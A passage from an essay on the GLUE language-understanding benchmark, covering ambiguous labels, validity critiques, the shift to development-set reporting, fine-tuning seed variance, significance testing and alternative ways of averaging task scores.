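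Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish this problem of unclear guidelines from careless labeling mistakes and from examples that allow more than one reasonable reading. As an example of the last, they note that English speakers differ on whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". They cite a 2019 study by Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski that found 20% of examples across several entailment datasets to be significantly ambiguous. On such examples a model has an unfair advantage over a person, who gives their own judgment, because it has learned from the training set which label annotators usually choose. It can therefore score above any individual without understanding the sentences any better.

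By 2024, ambiguity may have accounted for most of the best models' remaining errors on MNLI. Madaan and colleagues read 40 examples that the largest Llama 3.1 model had been marked wrong on and found some room for interpretation in every one. They also checked these examples against ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels for each. In one case 31 of the 100 people agreed with the model, and in another the majority agreed with the model rather than with the official MNLI label. The audit was small and covered only the model's errors on one task. Some of the answers marked correct also went against the majority of the 100 people.

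This probably helps to explain why, in results from 2026, Grok 4.7 scored 16 points lower than a fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI but 22 points higher than a larger RoBERTa on ANLI. RoBERTa had learned from MNLI's training set how its annotators apply the labels, while Grok had only a short instruction. At this level, an MNLI score partly measures familiarity with the annotators' habits.

### What the tasks leave out

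Even with perfect labels, GLUE would have tested only a small part of language use. All of its text is in English. No input is longer than two sentences, so it can't test whether a model follows an argument across a page or keeps track of a conversation. It also doesn't test writing, because the model only picks a label or gives a number.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that the organisers did not choose the tasks systematically. A test of general language understanding should start from a theory of which skills understanding involves and then sample them. GLUE's organisers reused existing datasets instead. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience" and note that GLUE has no task on pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond what their words literally say. (They also write that GLUE's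 tasks came from a set of 30 proposals. Those proposals were for SuperGLUE, but the criticism applies at least as well to GLUE.)

Another objection is that GLUE mixes knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. Someone who has learned how "no" and "every" work can use that in any text, but there is no natural limit to the facts one could learn about everyday objects such as pins and carrots. A single average can't show which kind of knowledge a model has gained. The diagnostic set partly addresses this by tagging logic and world knowledge separately.

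### The validity argument and the reply

Psychologists say that a test of an ability that can't be observed directly has construct validity if its scores reflect that ability. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides the evidence for this into types, two of which apply easily to GLUE. A test has content validity if it covers the whole ability, not only the parts that are easy to measure. GLUE's narrow formats count against its content validity. A test has criterion validity if its scores correlate with some outside measure of the ability, such as performance in real use. GLUE's organisers did not offer evidence of such a correlation.

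Bowman, one of GLUE's creators, accepted much of this criticism. Bowman and Dahl wrote that evaluation was "broken" for many language understanding tasks, and that they knew of no benchmark for a difficult, broad task that met all their criteria. They say a valid benchmark must cover the full range of language in its domain, plausibly test every skill the task needs, and prevent models from getting near human scores without those skills. Improvement on a valid benchmark should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task in the same domain. MNLI does badly on the second and third requirements, because about 54% of its examples can be solved without the premise and it almost never penalises the overlap rules.

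However, they did not think harder examples would solve the problem. If researchers build a test from one model's errors, as with ANLI and much of AdvGLUE, a new model can do well just by making different errors. Such a test may also leave out skills that the old model had mastered. ELECTRA's low AdvGLUE score shows that making different errors doesn't always help, but the objection is a good reason not to treat AdvGLUE as a better measure of understanding than GLUE.

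Like GLUE, many other benchmarks lack evidence of validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of the ability being tested or no definition, and slightly less than half had no justification or evidence of construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two more criteria to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity requires scores on tests of the same ability to rise and fall together, and discriminant validity requires them to be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities. MNLI and HANS are both meant to test inference, but a fine-tuned BERT scores 84% on MNLI and about 52% on HANS.

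The reply is that GLUE was built to compare methods, and can do this without fully measuring understanding. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues describe it as a challenge that allowed "straightforward comparison" between ways of transferring knowledge from one task to another. The original GLUE paper didn't present its models as understanding language, and reports that they failed on the diagnostic set, "often spectacularly". Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful and that GLUE can show whether a model performs well across its nine tasks, but they object to the word "general".

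GLUE scores were fairly good for comparing methods. While the best GLUE score rose from 70.0 to 88.4, the best $R_3$ on the diagnostic set rose from 0.28 to 0.42, even though that set did not count towards the score. BERT scored higher than three older networks on MNLI and also had the best results on two of the three HANS rules. The order of the six models in the table above on AdvGLUE agrees only weakly with their order on ordinary examples (Spearman correlation 0.37). Nearly all of the disagreement comes from ELECTRA, and without it the correlation is 0.9. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but methods that did better on GLUE usually also did better on tests that GLUE's designers had not made.

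Two models fine-tuned on MNLI have had the same chance to learn its cues and its annotators' habits, so the difference between their scores can still reflect a real difference in quality. This reasoning doesn't extend to comparisons between models and people, because the crowdworkers behind the human baseline had seen only 20 examples.

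## Why papers turned to development-set results

Most papers that use GLUE today report scores on the development sets, whose labels anyone can download. In 2018, papers gave test scores as their main results, and researchers used the development sets to choose between runs and for side experiments. By the end of 2020, one prominent group had moved its test scores to an appendix. The reasons for the change were mostly good, but many researchers now report scores on the same examples they used to choose their model.

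### From one submission to a median of ten

Devlin and colleagues used the development and test sets in the standard way for BERT. For each task they tried four learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step) and kept the one with the best development score. The larger BERT was sometimes unstable on the small tasks, so they fine-tuned it several times and again kept the best run. They then submitted each of the two BERT models once and reported the test scores as their main GLUE results.

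The BERT paper reports development-set results for its ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a method to see how much it matters. To measure the effect of model size, it compares six BERT models, averaging five fine-tuning runs per model on each of three tasks, or 90 runs in all. A submission holds one run per task, so getting test scores for these runs would have taken 30 submissions, or 15 days at two a day.

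In July 2019, Liu and colleagues reported two sets of GLUE results for RoBERTa. On the development sets, they fine-tuned single models and reported the median over five random seeds, the numbers that fix random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. On the test sets, they used ensembles and the special methods for QNLI and WNLI. Only the development results compared single models with BERT and XLNet, and Liu and colleagues based their doubts about the importance of architecture on that comparison. ALBERT's developers did much the same in September, reporting medians of five runs on the tasks where scores varied a lot.

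ELECTRA, which Stanford University and Google released in 2020, learns to spot words that a small auxiliary model has replaced. In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) raised the number of runs to ten and reported most of their results on the development sets. Later that year they built Electric, a variant that scores how likely each word is in its context. In the main text of *Pre-Training Transformers as Energy-Based Cloze Models*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) gave only development results for GLUE. They called these more reliable because a fine-tuned model's score depends heavily on the random seed, and GLUE scores one submitted model rather than the median of several.

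A team could submit ten runs separately and calculate the median score itself instead of relying on one run, but this would take five days per model at two submissions a day, and nearly two months under a cap of six a month.

Some developers kept reporting test scores. The March 2020 release *Smaller BERT Models* lists GLUE test scores between 64.2 and 73.5 for four compact versions of BERT. All four scored 62.3 on WNLI, slightly below the majority-class baseline.

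### How much the random seed matters

The problem was known well before Electric. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, trained BERT on a large labelled task such as MNLI before fine-tuning it on a smaller one. For the four tasks with little training data (CoLA, MRPC, STS-B and RTE), they fine-tuned the larger BERT 20 times per experiment and reported the best run on the development set. Before submitting to the leaderboard, they did 80 more runs and picked the best of the 100. Some runs scored close to random guessing, and the extra training on a large task made such failures rarer.

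Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on a much larger scale in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They fine-tuned the larger BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the output layer between runs. Both sources of randomness mattered about equally. All figures in the table are development scores.

| | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
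|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result for BERT that they cite | 90.7 | 70.4 | 62.1 | 93.2 |
| Best of 625 runs (225 for SST-2) | 91.4 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 95.1 |
| Standard deviation over all runs | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.3 |

On RTE, the best run got 214 of the 277 examples right, compared with 195 for the earlier result. On MRPC, BERT's best run beat the published scores of XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT. But RoBERTa's 90.9 was the median of five runs and BERT's 91.4 was the best of 625, so the difference reflects the number of attempts more than the quality of the models.

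The large standard deviations come partly from failed runs, which scored about the same as the majority-class baseline. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced these failures to a detail of BERT's training recipe. BERT uses an optimiser called Adam, which sets the size of each step from running averages of earlier gradients. The averages start at zero and are misleading at first, so standard Adam multiplies the learning rate at step $t$ by

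$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}}{1-\beta_1^{\,t}}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how quickly the averages forget old gradients. With the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, this factor is 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.31 at the hundredth. BERT's recipe left it out, which made the tenth step more than six times as large as in standard Adam. In the failed runs, almost no gradient reached the lower layers of the network, and the model stopped learning.

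Mosbach and colleagues found that the number of training steps mattered more than the number of examples, although many researchers had blamed the small training sets for failed runs. They cut three training sets to 1,000 examples. Many more runs failed when they kept the usual number of passes through the data, but when they trained for as many steps as on the full data, the scores varied about as much as they had with the full data.

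"On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT" proposes a recipe that restores the bias correction BERT's version of the Adam optimiser leaves out, and makes 20 passes through the training data instead of BERT's three. The paper compares this recipe with BERT's and with Mixout, another method for stabilising fine-tuning, using 25 random seeds for each.

| Task | Recipe | Standard deviation | Mean | Best run |
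|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | BERT's | 4.5 | 50.9 | 67.5 |
| RTE | Mixout | 7.9 | 65.3 | 74.4 |
| RTE | Mosbach and colleagues' | 2.7 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | BERT's | 3.9 | 84.0 | 91.2 |
| MRPC | Mixout | 3.8 | 87.8 | 91.8 |
| MRPC | Mosbach and colleagues' | 0.8 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| CoLA | BERT's | 25.6 | 45.6 | 64.6 |
| CoLA | Mixout | 20.9 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| CoLA | Mosbach and colleagues' | 1.8 | 62.1 | 65.3 |

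On CoLA, the best runs of BERT's recipe and the new one score almost the same (64.6 and 65.3), although their means are 16.5 points apart. On RTE, Mixout has the best single run but the new recipe has the best mean, so which method ranks first depends on the statistic used.

The best score also depends on how many runs a team does. If scores on RTE follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, the best of five runs will be 3.1 points above the mean on average, and the best of 20 will be 5.0 points above it. A team that does 20 runs therefore gains about two points over a team that does five, even if their methods are equally good. Medians and means don't have this bias, which is a strong reason to report them.

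### Ablations, leaderboard methods and convenience

The seed studies support running each experiment several times, which favours the development set only because test submissions were limited. Dodge and colleagues' 625 runs per task would have needed at least 625 submissions, which would take more than ten months at two a day. That would have given only one score per run, and they wanted to see how scores changed during training. Ablations also need multiple scores, though fewer, and reporting them on the development set was already normal in 2018.

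Another reason was that leaderboard scores had become hard to compare. For its test submission, ELECTRA used the MNLI starting point for RTE and STS-B, a special method for WNLI, and an ensemble of the best 10 of 30 models for each task. Clark and colleagues write in the ELECTRA paper that such tricks make "clear scientific comparisons more difficult", partly because each paper implements them differently. They also submitted the same pre-trained model without the tricks, and its average on the eight tasks other than WNLI fell from 90.0 to 88.6. This 1.4-point drop is about the same size as ELECTRA's official lead over RoBERTa (89.4 to 88.1).

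(RoBERTa's score is 88.1 here and not 88.5 because GLUE had by then banned the ranking method for QNLI. Without it, RoBERTa's QNLI score is 95.4, down from 98.9.)

I don't think comparability was a decisive reason to switch from test results to development-set results, since the ELECTRA paper reports test scores for single models without special methods. A rule or a shared habit of submitting such models would have made test scores comparable.

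Convenience probably mattered a lot too, though it is harder to document. Researchers can get a development score within seconds of finishing training. A test submission needs predictions for all nine tasks and the diagnostic set, which is a lot of extra work for someone who studies only RTE, MRPC and CoLA, as Mosbach and colleagues mostly did. Also, once development results for BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa had been published, anyone who wanted to compare their own results with them needed development results too.

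Clark and colleagues gave seed variance as their reason for reporting development-set results, which was a good reason in 2020. But Mosbach and colleagues cut the standard deviation on CoLA from 25.6 to 1.8 points that same year, and papers kept reporting development-set results. This suggests that the limit on test submissions, convenience and the existing tables of results have done more than seed variance to keep the practice going.

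### Development and test scores side by side

The appendix to the Electric paper gives both development-set and test-set scores for three models of the same size. The averages below cover eight of the nine tasks, leaving out WNLI.

| Model | Average, development | Average, test | RTE, development | RTE, test | CoLA, development | CoLA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.2 | 80.9 | 68.5 | 66.4 | 58.4 | 52.1 |
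| Electric | 84.1 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 67.3 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| ELECTRA | 85.1 | 83.5 | 76.3 | 73.1 | 65.8 | 59.7 |

On RTE, Electric leads BERT by 4.9 points on the development set and by 0.9 on the test set. On CoLA, ELECTRA is four points ahead of Electric on the development set but 1.8 points behind on the test set, so a reader who saw only the development results would be wrong about which model does better on the test set.

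However, the development and test scores differ in more than the examples used. The development figures are medians of ten runs, while each test figure for Electric and ELECTRA comes from a single model, the best of ten on the development set. The BERT scores are even less comparable, because the test scores come from Devlin and colleagues' 2018 submission, but the development average matches a version that Clark and colleagues trained themselves. Part of the change in Electric's RTE lead may therefore come from comparing it with two different versions of BERT. The reversal on CoLA doesn't have this problem, but it rests on one run of each model and could be due to chance.

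The average scores, however, rank the three models in the same order on both sets, and the gaps hardly change. Electric is 1.9 points ahead of BERT on the development sets and 1.7 on the test sets, and ELECTRA is about one point ahead of Electric on both. The development sets were good enough here for an overall ranking of models a point or more apart, but much less reliable for claims about a single small task.

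All three averages are 1.3 to 1.6 points lower on the test sets. Picking the best of ten runs should have raised Electric's and ELECTRA's test scores, if it had any effect. The test sets may be a little harder, or the developers' earlier choices may have fitted the development sets too closely. These figures are consistent with both explanations.

### Choosing and reporting on the same examples

Liu and colleagues tried six combinations of batch size and learning rate for each task. They trained for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, and used early stopping, which keeps the version of the model that scored best on the development set. They then reported the score on the same development examples they had used to choose the settings and the stopping point.

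Taking the median over five seeds doesn't remove this bias, because each of the five scores is already the best of several. Suppose a model has stopped improving, but its development score still moves up and down from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of one point. If the movements are independent, the best of ten epochs will be 1.5 points too high on average. Every seed gets roughly the same bonus, and so does the median. (Neighbouring epochs make similar mistakes, so the real bonus is probably smaller.)

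Dodge and colleagues got a higher best score when they evaluated their models ten times per epoch than when they did so once per epoch or only at the end of training. They recommend frequent evaluation, which is reasonable for finding a good model if the final score comes from a separate set. On RTE, however, 625 runs with about 30 evaluations each produce almost 19,000 scores on the same 277 examples. The best of these, 77.3, is therefore likely to be higher than the same model would score on new examples.

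There is some evidence that certain seeds are really better. One set of starting weights had the best average on both CoLA and RTE, the second best on MRPC and the third best on SST-2, and quirks of a single development set can't explain success on four. But the worst seeds stood out largely because more of their runs failed. The finding is therefore useful for avoiding failures, but it provides little evidence about whether the very best run is as good as its score suggests.

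When two methods get the same amount of tuning, most of the bias should cancel out. It won't cancel if a paper tunes its new method carefully and copies the older method's score from an earlier publication. Clark and colleagues reused ELECTRA's settings for Electric without any tuning. This would tend to favour ELECTRA on the development sets, and on CoLA ELECTRA's score did drop far more than Electric's between development and test. But the opposite happened on RTE, so the table shows no clear sign of the effect.

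### Why the averages don't match

Development averages usually leave out WNLI because ordinary fine-tuning can't beat the majority-class baseline on it, and this omission raises the average. Mercier (2021), in *Efficient transfer learning for NLP with ELECTRA*, rebuilt the smallest ELECTRA model from scratch and got a development average of 79.2 without WNLI, but 76.7 with the majority-class score for WNLI and GLUE's official metrics. Mercier could not fully reproduce the averages in the ELECTRA paper and attributed the discrepancy to the treatment of WNLI. The published results also lacked any measure of spread, which made it harder to tell whether the rebuilt model was correct.

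QQP causes a different mismatch. Phang and colleagues' best BERT had an F1 of 88.5 on the development set and 71.9 on the test set, while its accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 89.4%. The main cause is that duplicates are rarer in the test set, but the test pairs are probably somewhat harder as well. If 37% of the development pairs are duplicates, as in the training data, the model found 88% of the duplicates and wrongly labeled about 7% of the other pairs as duplicates. With the same error rates on a test set in which 14% to 24% of the pairs are duplicates, its F1 would be between 77 and 84 and its accuracy about 92%, both higher than its actual test scores. Many papers avoid most of the mismatch by reporting only accuracy, as both papers by Clark and colleagues do.

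QQP and WNLI can make a development average look closer to the official score than it is. Phang and colleagues report averages over all nine tasks of 82.6 on the development sets and 81.8 on the test sets. QQP alone lowered the test average by 1.0 point, but WNLI coincidentally offset this by raising it 1.0 point. WNLI raised the average because its majority answer is right for 56.3% of the development examples and 65.1% of the test examples.

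Most of the remaining difference comes from RTE, MRPC and STS-B, where the scores fell by 3.3, 2.7 and 2.4 points. These are three of the four tasks on which Phang and colleagues had picked the best of many runs, so selection probably contributed. But on CoLA, the fourth, the score was 62.1 on both the development and test sets. STS-B's test set also seems harder in general, since GPT lost several points on it too.

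### Ways to separate choosing from reporting

The simplest remedy is to make all choices on the development set and then submit once, as Devlin and colleagues did. The result, however, depends on a single seed.

For results without a submission, researchers can hold back some labelled examples for choosing between models. On the large tasks, this barely reduces the training data. Researchers can set aside 1,000 of QQP's 364,000 training pairs and keep the whole development set for the final score. MNLI has two development sets, so a researcher could choose a model on one and report its score on the other. RTE is much harder to handle because it is small. Setting aside 277 training examples would remove 11% of the training data, and splitting the development set in half would leave about 139 examples for the final score and make that score much noisier. Some papers hold back extra training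 examples on the large tasks and split the development set on the small ones.

Another option is to make fewer choices using the development set. Mosbach and colleagues found that BERT's development accuracy on RTE did not fall even when they trained until the training loss was almost zero. Researchers who train for a fixed number of epochs don't need the development set to decide when to stop.

Dodge and colleagues also proposed a way to compare papers with different budgets, which is to report the expected best score for each number of runs. Let $F(v)$ be the share of a paper's runs that scored $v$ or less, and $F(v^-)$ the share that scored less than $v$. If someone draws $k$ of these runs at random, with repeats allowed, the expected best score is

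$$\sum_v v\left[F(v)^k-F(v^-)^k\right]$$

where the sum covers every distinct score. The bracket is the probability that the best of the $k$ runs scored exactly $v$. With this curve, a reader can compare two methods at five runs each, even if one team made 20 and the other 100. It corrects for unequal numbers of runs but not for using the same examples to choose and to report.

### Current use and exposed labels

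The practice of reporting development-set results spread from new pre-trained models to methods for training them with fewer resources. In 2021, Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced LoRA, a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning that leaves the pre-trained weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. For RoBERTa, they reported the median development-set score over five seeds, using the best epoch of each run. Researchers who propose new optimisers often fine-tune RoBERTa on the same tasks to show that using fewer resources loses little accuracy, and they usually use the development sets as test sets. Developers of compact encoders such as NeoBERT and UltraBERT also still report GLUE scores.

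Newer models may have been trained on GLUE's labels, which was hardly a problem in 2018. BERT's pre-training text included English Wikipedia, so it probably contained many of the sentences in QNLI, but without the questions or the labels. GLUE's training and development labels have now been on the web for eight years, and a large crawl of the web can include them. In 2023, Shahriar Golchin and Mihai Surdeanu gave GPT-4 the name of a dataset and the beginning of one of its examples and asked it to complete the example. They concluded that GPT-4's training data included WNLI. The files that contain WNLI's training and development examples also contain the labels, so GPT-4 may well have been trained on those too.

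Some models are deliberately trained on GLUE data. When Google fine-tuned a model called FLAN to follow instructions in 2021, it included the training sets of several GLUE tasks. This is legitimate, but testing such a model on GLUE afterwards doesn't measure how well it handles an unfamiliar task.

It is unclear how much exposure raises scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for exposure to MNLI and found no link with how well models did when nouns were removed from the examples, but that tested for shortcuts, not memorised answers. For an encoder fine-tuned on 393,000 MNLI examples, earlier exposure to some of them probably makes little difference. Exposure to the development labels is more serious, because a model could then recall an answer it is supposed to work out. The four test sets whose labels were never public don't have this problem.

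## How small a difference the test sets can show

In July 2019, RoBERTa took first place on the leaderboard with a GLUE score of 88.5, ahead of XLNet's 88.4. Each additional correct answer on WNLI's 146 test examples raises the GLUE score by 100/(9 × 146), or about 0.08 points, so one or two more correct answers could have closed that gap.

RoBERTa did better on these test examples, but researchers usually want to know which model would do better on other sentences of the same kind. So they treat the test set as a random sample from a much larger supply of examples and ask how much a score would change with a different sample.

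### Sampling error

Suppose a model would get a share $p$ of an endless supply of examples right. On a random sample of $n$ examples, its accuracy has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 2.5 points on WNLI, 0.7 on MRPC and SST-2, 0.55 on RTE and 0.05 on QQP. About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the true value, so a WNLI score of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy from 85% to 95%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many examples.

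CoLA scores are about as noisy as WNLI scores, although CoLA's test set is seven times larger. About 70% of its sentences are acceptable. For a model that labels the same share acceptable, the Matthews correlation is $1-e/(2\times 0.7\times 0.3)$, where $e$ is the share of wrong answers. A one-point change in accuracy therefore changes the Matthews correlation by about 2.4 points, and the correlation's sampling error is larger than that of accuracy by the same factor. At a score of 70, the standard error is about 2.4 points.

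Even if the other seven tasks had no sampling error at all, these two would give the GLUE score a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2.5^2+2.4^2}}{9}\approx 0.4$$

Sampling error makes the date on which models passed people less certain than it looks. In June 2019, MT-DNN led the human score by 0.5 points (87.6 to 87.1). Nangia and Bowman had estimated the human score from 500 examples per task (145 for WNLI), and CoLA and WNLI alone give that estimate a standard error of about 0.45 points. MT-DNN's score also had sampling error, so a different sample could easily have put people ahead. ALBERT's lead of 2.3 points in September was probably too large for a different sample to reverse.

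### McNemar's test

Two models on a leaderboard answer the same questions, which makes comparing them easier than the separate standard errors suggest. An example that both get right, or both get wrong, gives no information about which is better. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the examples on which exactly one model is right. If $b$ is the number that only the first model gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right, the statistic is

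$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the models are equally good, each of these disagreements is like a coin toss, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Researchers call a difference significant if it passes that threshold. (Both $b$ and $c$ must be counts. With shares of the test set in their place, the result is too small by a factor of $n$.)

Suppose a new model gets 11 more of MRPC's 1,725 test examples right than the old one, a gain of 0.64 points. The two models disagree on 103 examples, of which the new model gets 57 right and the old one 46. Then

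$$\chi^2=\frac{(57-46)^2}{57+46}=\frac{121}{103}\approx 1.2$$

The difference is not significant, because two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 28% of the time. With 103 disagreements, the new model would need a lead of 21 examples, or 1.2 points, for the difference to be significant. If the models had disagreed on only 21 examples, split 16 to 5, the lead would still have been 11, but the statistic would have been 5.8, which is significant. Two accuracy figures are therefore not enough to tell whether a difference is significant, and the leaderboard doesn't show how often two models disagree.

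The same reasoning gives a rough threshold for the GLUE score. If two models disagree on 6% of the examples in WNLI and CoLA, the difference between their GLUE scores has a standard error of about 0.3 from those two tasks alone, so a lead must be at least 0.6 points to be significant. BERT's lead of 7.7 points over GPT is well above that, but the leads of RoBERTa over XLNet (0.1), T-NLRv5 over DeBERTa (0.4) and Vega v1 over T-NLRv5 (0.1) are below it.

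### Statistical power

A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it gives a significant result when one model really is better by a certain amount, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The smallest true difference that reaches this level is the minimum detectable effect. If $d$ is the share of examples on which exactly one model is right, it is approximately

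$$\text{MDE}\approx(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated this effect for the GLUE tasks that report accuracy. They needed to know how often good models disagree, so they obtained the test predictions of ten models, including BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa, ALBERT and T5, from GLUE's organisers and the models' developers. From these they fitted a formula for the share of examples on which two models give the same answer:

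$$\text{agreement}=0.4142+0.5819\times\text{lower accuracy}-0.4662\times\text{difference in accuracy}$$

The formula fitted the data well ($R^2=0.97$). The more accurate two models are, the less they disagree, so smaller differences become detectable.

They also collected 57 claims of a new best result from 14 papers on models that scored at least as high as BERT. The table compares the average claimed gain with the minimum detectable effect against the best model of May 2020. The last column shows the gain they predicted for the next record, based on the trend in those papers. All figures are in percentage points of accuracy.

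| Task | Best accuracy | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed gain | Predicted next gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 94.5 | 5.26 | 1.72 | −1.17 |
| MRPC | 92.0 | 1.62 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| SST-2 | 97.2 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| RTE | 91.7 | 1.23 | 3.89 | 1.11 |
| QNLI | 97.5 | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| MNLI, matched | 91.6 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 91.3 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 0.34 |
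| QQP | 91.0 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

On WNLI, MRPC and SST-2, the average claimed gain was well below what the test set could reliably detect. In the most extreme case, WNLI, the best model had eight wrong answers left. To show a reliably detectable gain, a new model would have had to correct nearly all of them without making new mistakes.

The other tasks look better, partly because their averages include large early gains such as BERT's. Because gains shrink as scores approach 100, the last column is a better guide to what the test sets could still show in 2020. The predicted gain was larger than the minimum detectable effect only on QNLI. On QQP it was slightly smaller, even with 391,000 test examples.

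Most of the 14 papers reported no significance test on the test set, so Card and colleagues estimated what the result of one would have been. They predicted each claim's gain and agreement rate from all the other comparisons. By this estimate, 46% of the claims came from comparisons with adequate power, 51% would have been significant, and 37% met both conditions. Many of the models behind the other claims probably were better, but the result on that one task was weak evidence for it.

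The 14% that would have been significant without adequate power have a different problem: they exaggerate the true difference, because when power is low, only an unusually lucky result passes the threshold. In an example from the same paper, one model is truly 2 points better than another, and the two agree on 90% of examples. With a test set of 500 examples, power is only about 25%, and a significant result overstates the gain by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 examples, power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

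### Assumptions behind these estimates

The estimates depend most on the agreement rates. All ten models were strong and most had similar designs, so a very different model might disagree with them more often and need a larger lead. Card and colleagues fitted the formula on tasks with two labels, so the MNLI figures are an extrapolation. They also tried a method that needs no data on agreement. For MRPC, it gave a minimum detectable effect of 1.91 points, with a range from 0.45 to 2.48. Depending on the assumptions, 27% to 78% of the claimed gains were at least as large as the minimum detectable effect.

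The figures cover only accuracy, so they leave out CoLA and STS-B entirely, as well as the F1 scores for MRPC and QQP. They apply to comparisons between particular trained models, not between training methods. A method's results also vary with the random seed, which adds more noise.

The calculation also treats examples as independent draws, which isn't quite true of GLUE. Several WNLI examples come from the same puzzle, and MNLI's workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examines the effect of such dependence on MMLU-Pro, a newer benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. When Kotawala treated the questions as independent, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably. Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject raised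 the number to six.

Newer benchmarks have the same problem, even though they are often larger than most of GLUE's test sets. On an older public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, Kotawala found 11 of 40 comparisons too close to resolve. Kotawala's counts already take into account that the models answered the same questions. Without that adjustment, these comparisons would typically need about twice as many examples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports that none of eight safety test suites could reliably detect a drop in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%.

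Card and colleagues suggested enlarging or retiring MRPC and SST-2, and asked leaderboards to publish every model's development-set predictions so that others could measure agreement. Larger test sets become more important as models improve. Bowman and Dahl write that a few thousand examples are enough to detect a rise from 80% to 81%, but that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1%, which also cuts errors by 5%, takes about 100 times as many. That factor is probably too high, because more accurate models also disagree on fewer examples. Under the agreement formula above, the number of examples needed rises from about 10,000 to about 125,000.

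### The average and its critics

Results on several tasks can together be good evidence even when no single task shows a significant difference. If two models are equally good on nine unrelated tasks, one will score higher on all nine only about once in 256 comparisons. GLUE combines the tasks by averaging their scores, which takes into account the size of each difference as well as its direction.

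The GLUE score weights all tasks equally, whatever their size, but their metrics differ, so a point of accuracy adds about 0.27 to the score on CoLA and only 0.11 on RTE. A team that wants a higher average therefore has reason to work on CoLA first, whether or not judging grammaticality matters more than inference.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, object that averaging makes little sense when metrics have different scales. They propose ranking the systems on each task and adding up the ranks, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Stretching one task's scale then has no effect on the result. They tried this on 105 GLUE systems. The top three stayed the same, as did four of the top five and eight of the top ten. The Kendall correlation between the two full rankings was 0.92, which means that they order about 96% of all pairs of systems the same way.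 (The averages in the paper differ from the official GLUE scores, so this is not an exact comparison with the leaderboard.)

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, applied several voting rules to 30 systems from the GLUE leaderboard. Most rules picked the same winner as the average score, but two did not. The human baseline rose the most, by up to 13 places. It came second under a rule that counts only first places, because it had the best scores on tasks such as RTE and MNLI. That rule ignores its low scores on QQP and CoLA, which pull down its average.

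Rofin and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.41 between the Borda ranking and the average, far below the 0.92 that Colombo and colleagues found. The lower figure is hard to believe because, in the same table, both methods have the same seven systems at the top and the same seven at the bottom. For the correlation to be 0.41, the 16 in between would have to be in almost exactly the reverse order.

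*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) replaced the ordinary average with the geometric mean (the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ scores) and the harmonic mean, which both penalise low scores more heavily. The human baseline rose from 16th place to first, but this result also looks like a mistake. The paper gives DeBERTa a geometric mean of 86.3, whereas its nine task scores give about 90.4. The models' means apparently include their low scores on the diagnostic set, while the human mean doesn't. On the nine tasks alone, the human geometric mean is about 86.3, well below DeBERTa's. Rofin and colleagues also tried the geometric mean, and it left the top seven systems unchanged.

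### The case for a plain average

A weakness of rank-based rules, which the average doesn't share, is that adding a third model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose model A beats model B on five of the nine tasks and B beats A on four. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, A leads 14 to 13. If a model C then comes last on the five tasks A won and between B and A on the other four, B leads A 13 to 10.

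| | A's five tasks | B's four tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 2 | 4 × 0 | 10 |
| B | 5 × 1 | 4 × 2 | 13 |
| C | 5 × 0 | 4 × 1 | 4 |

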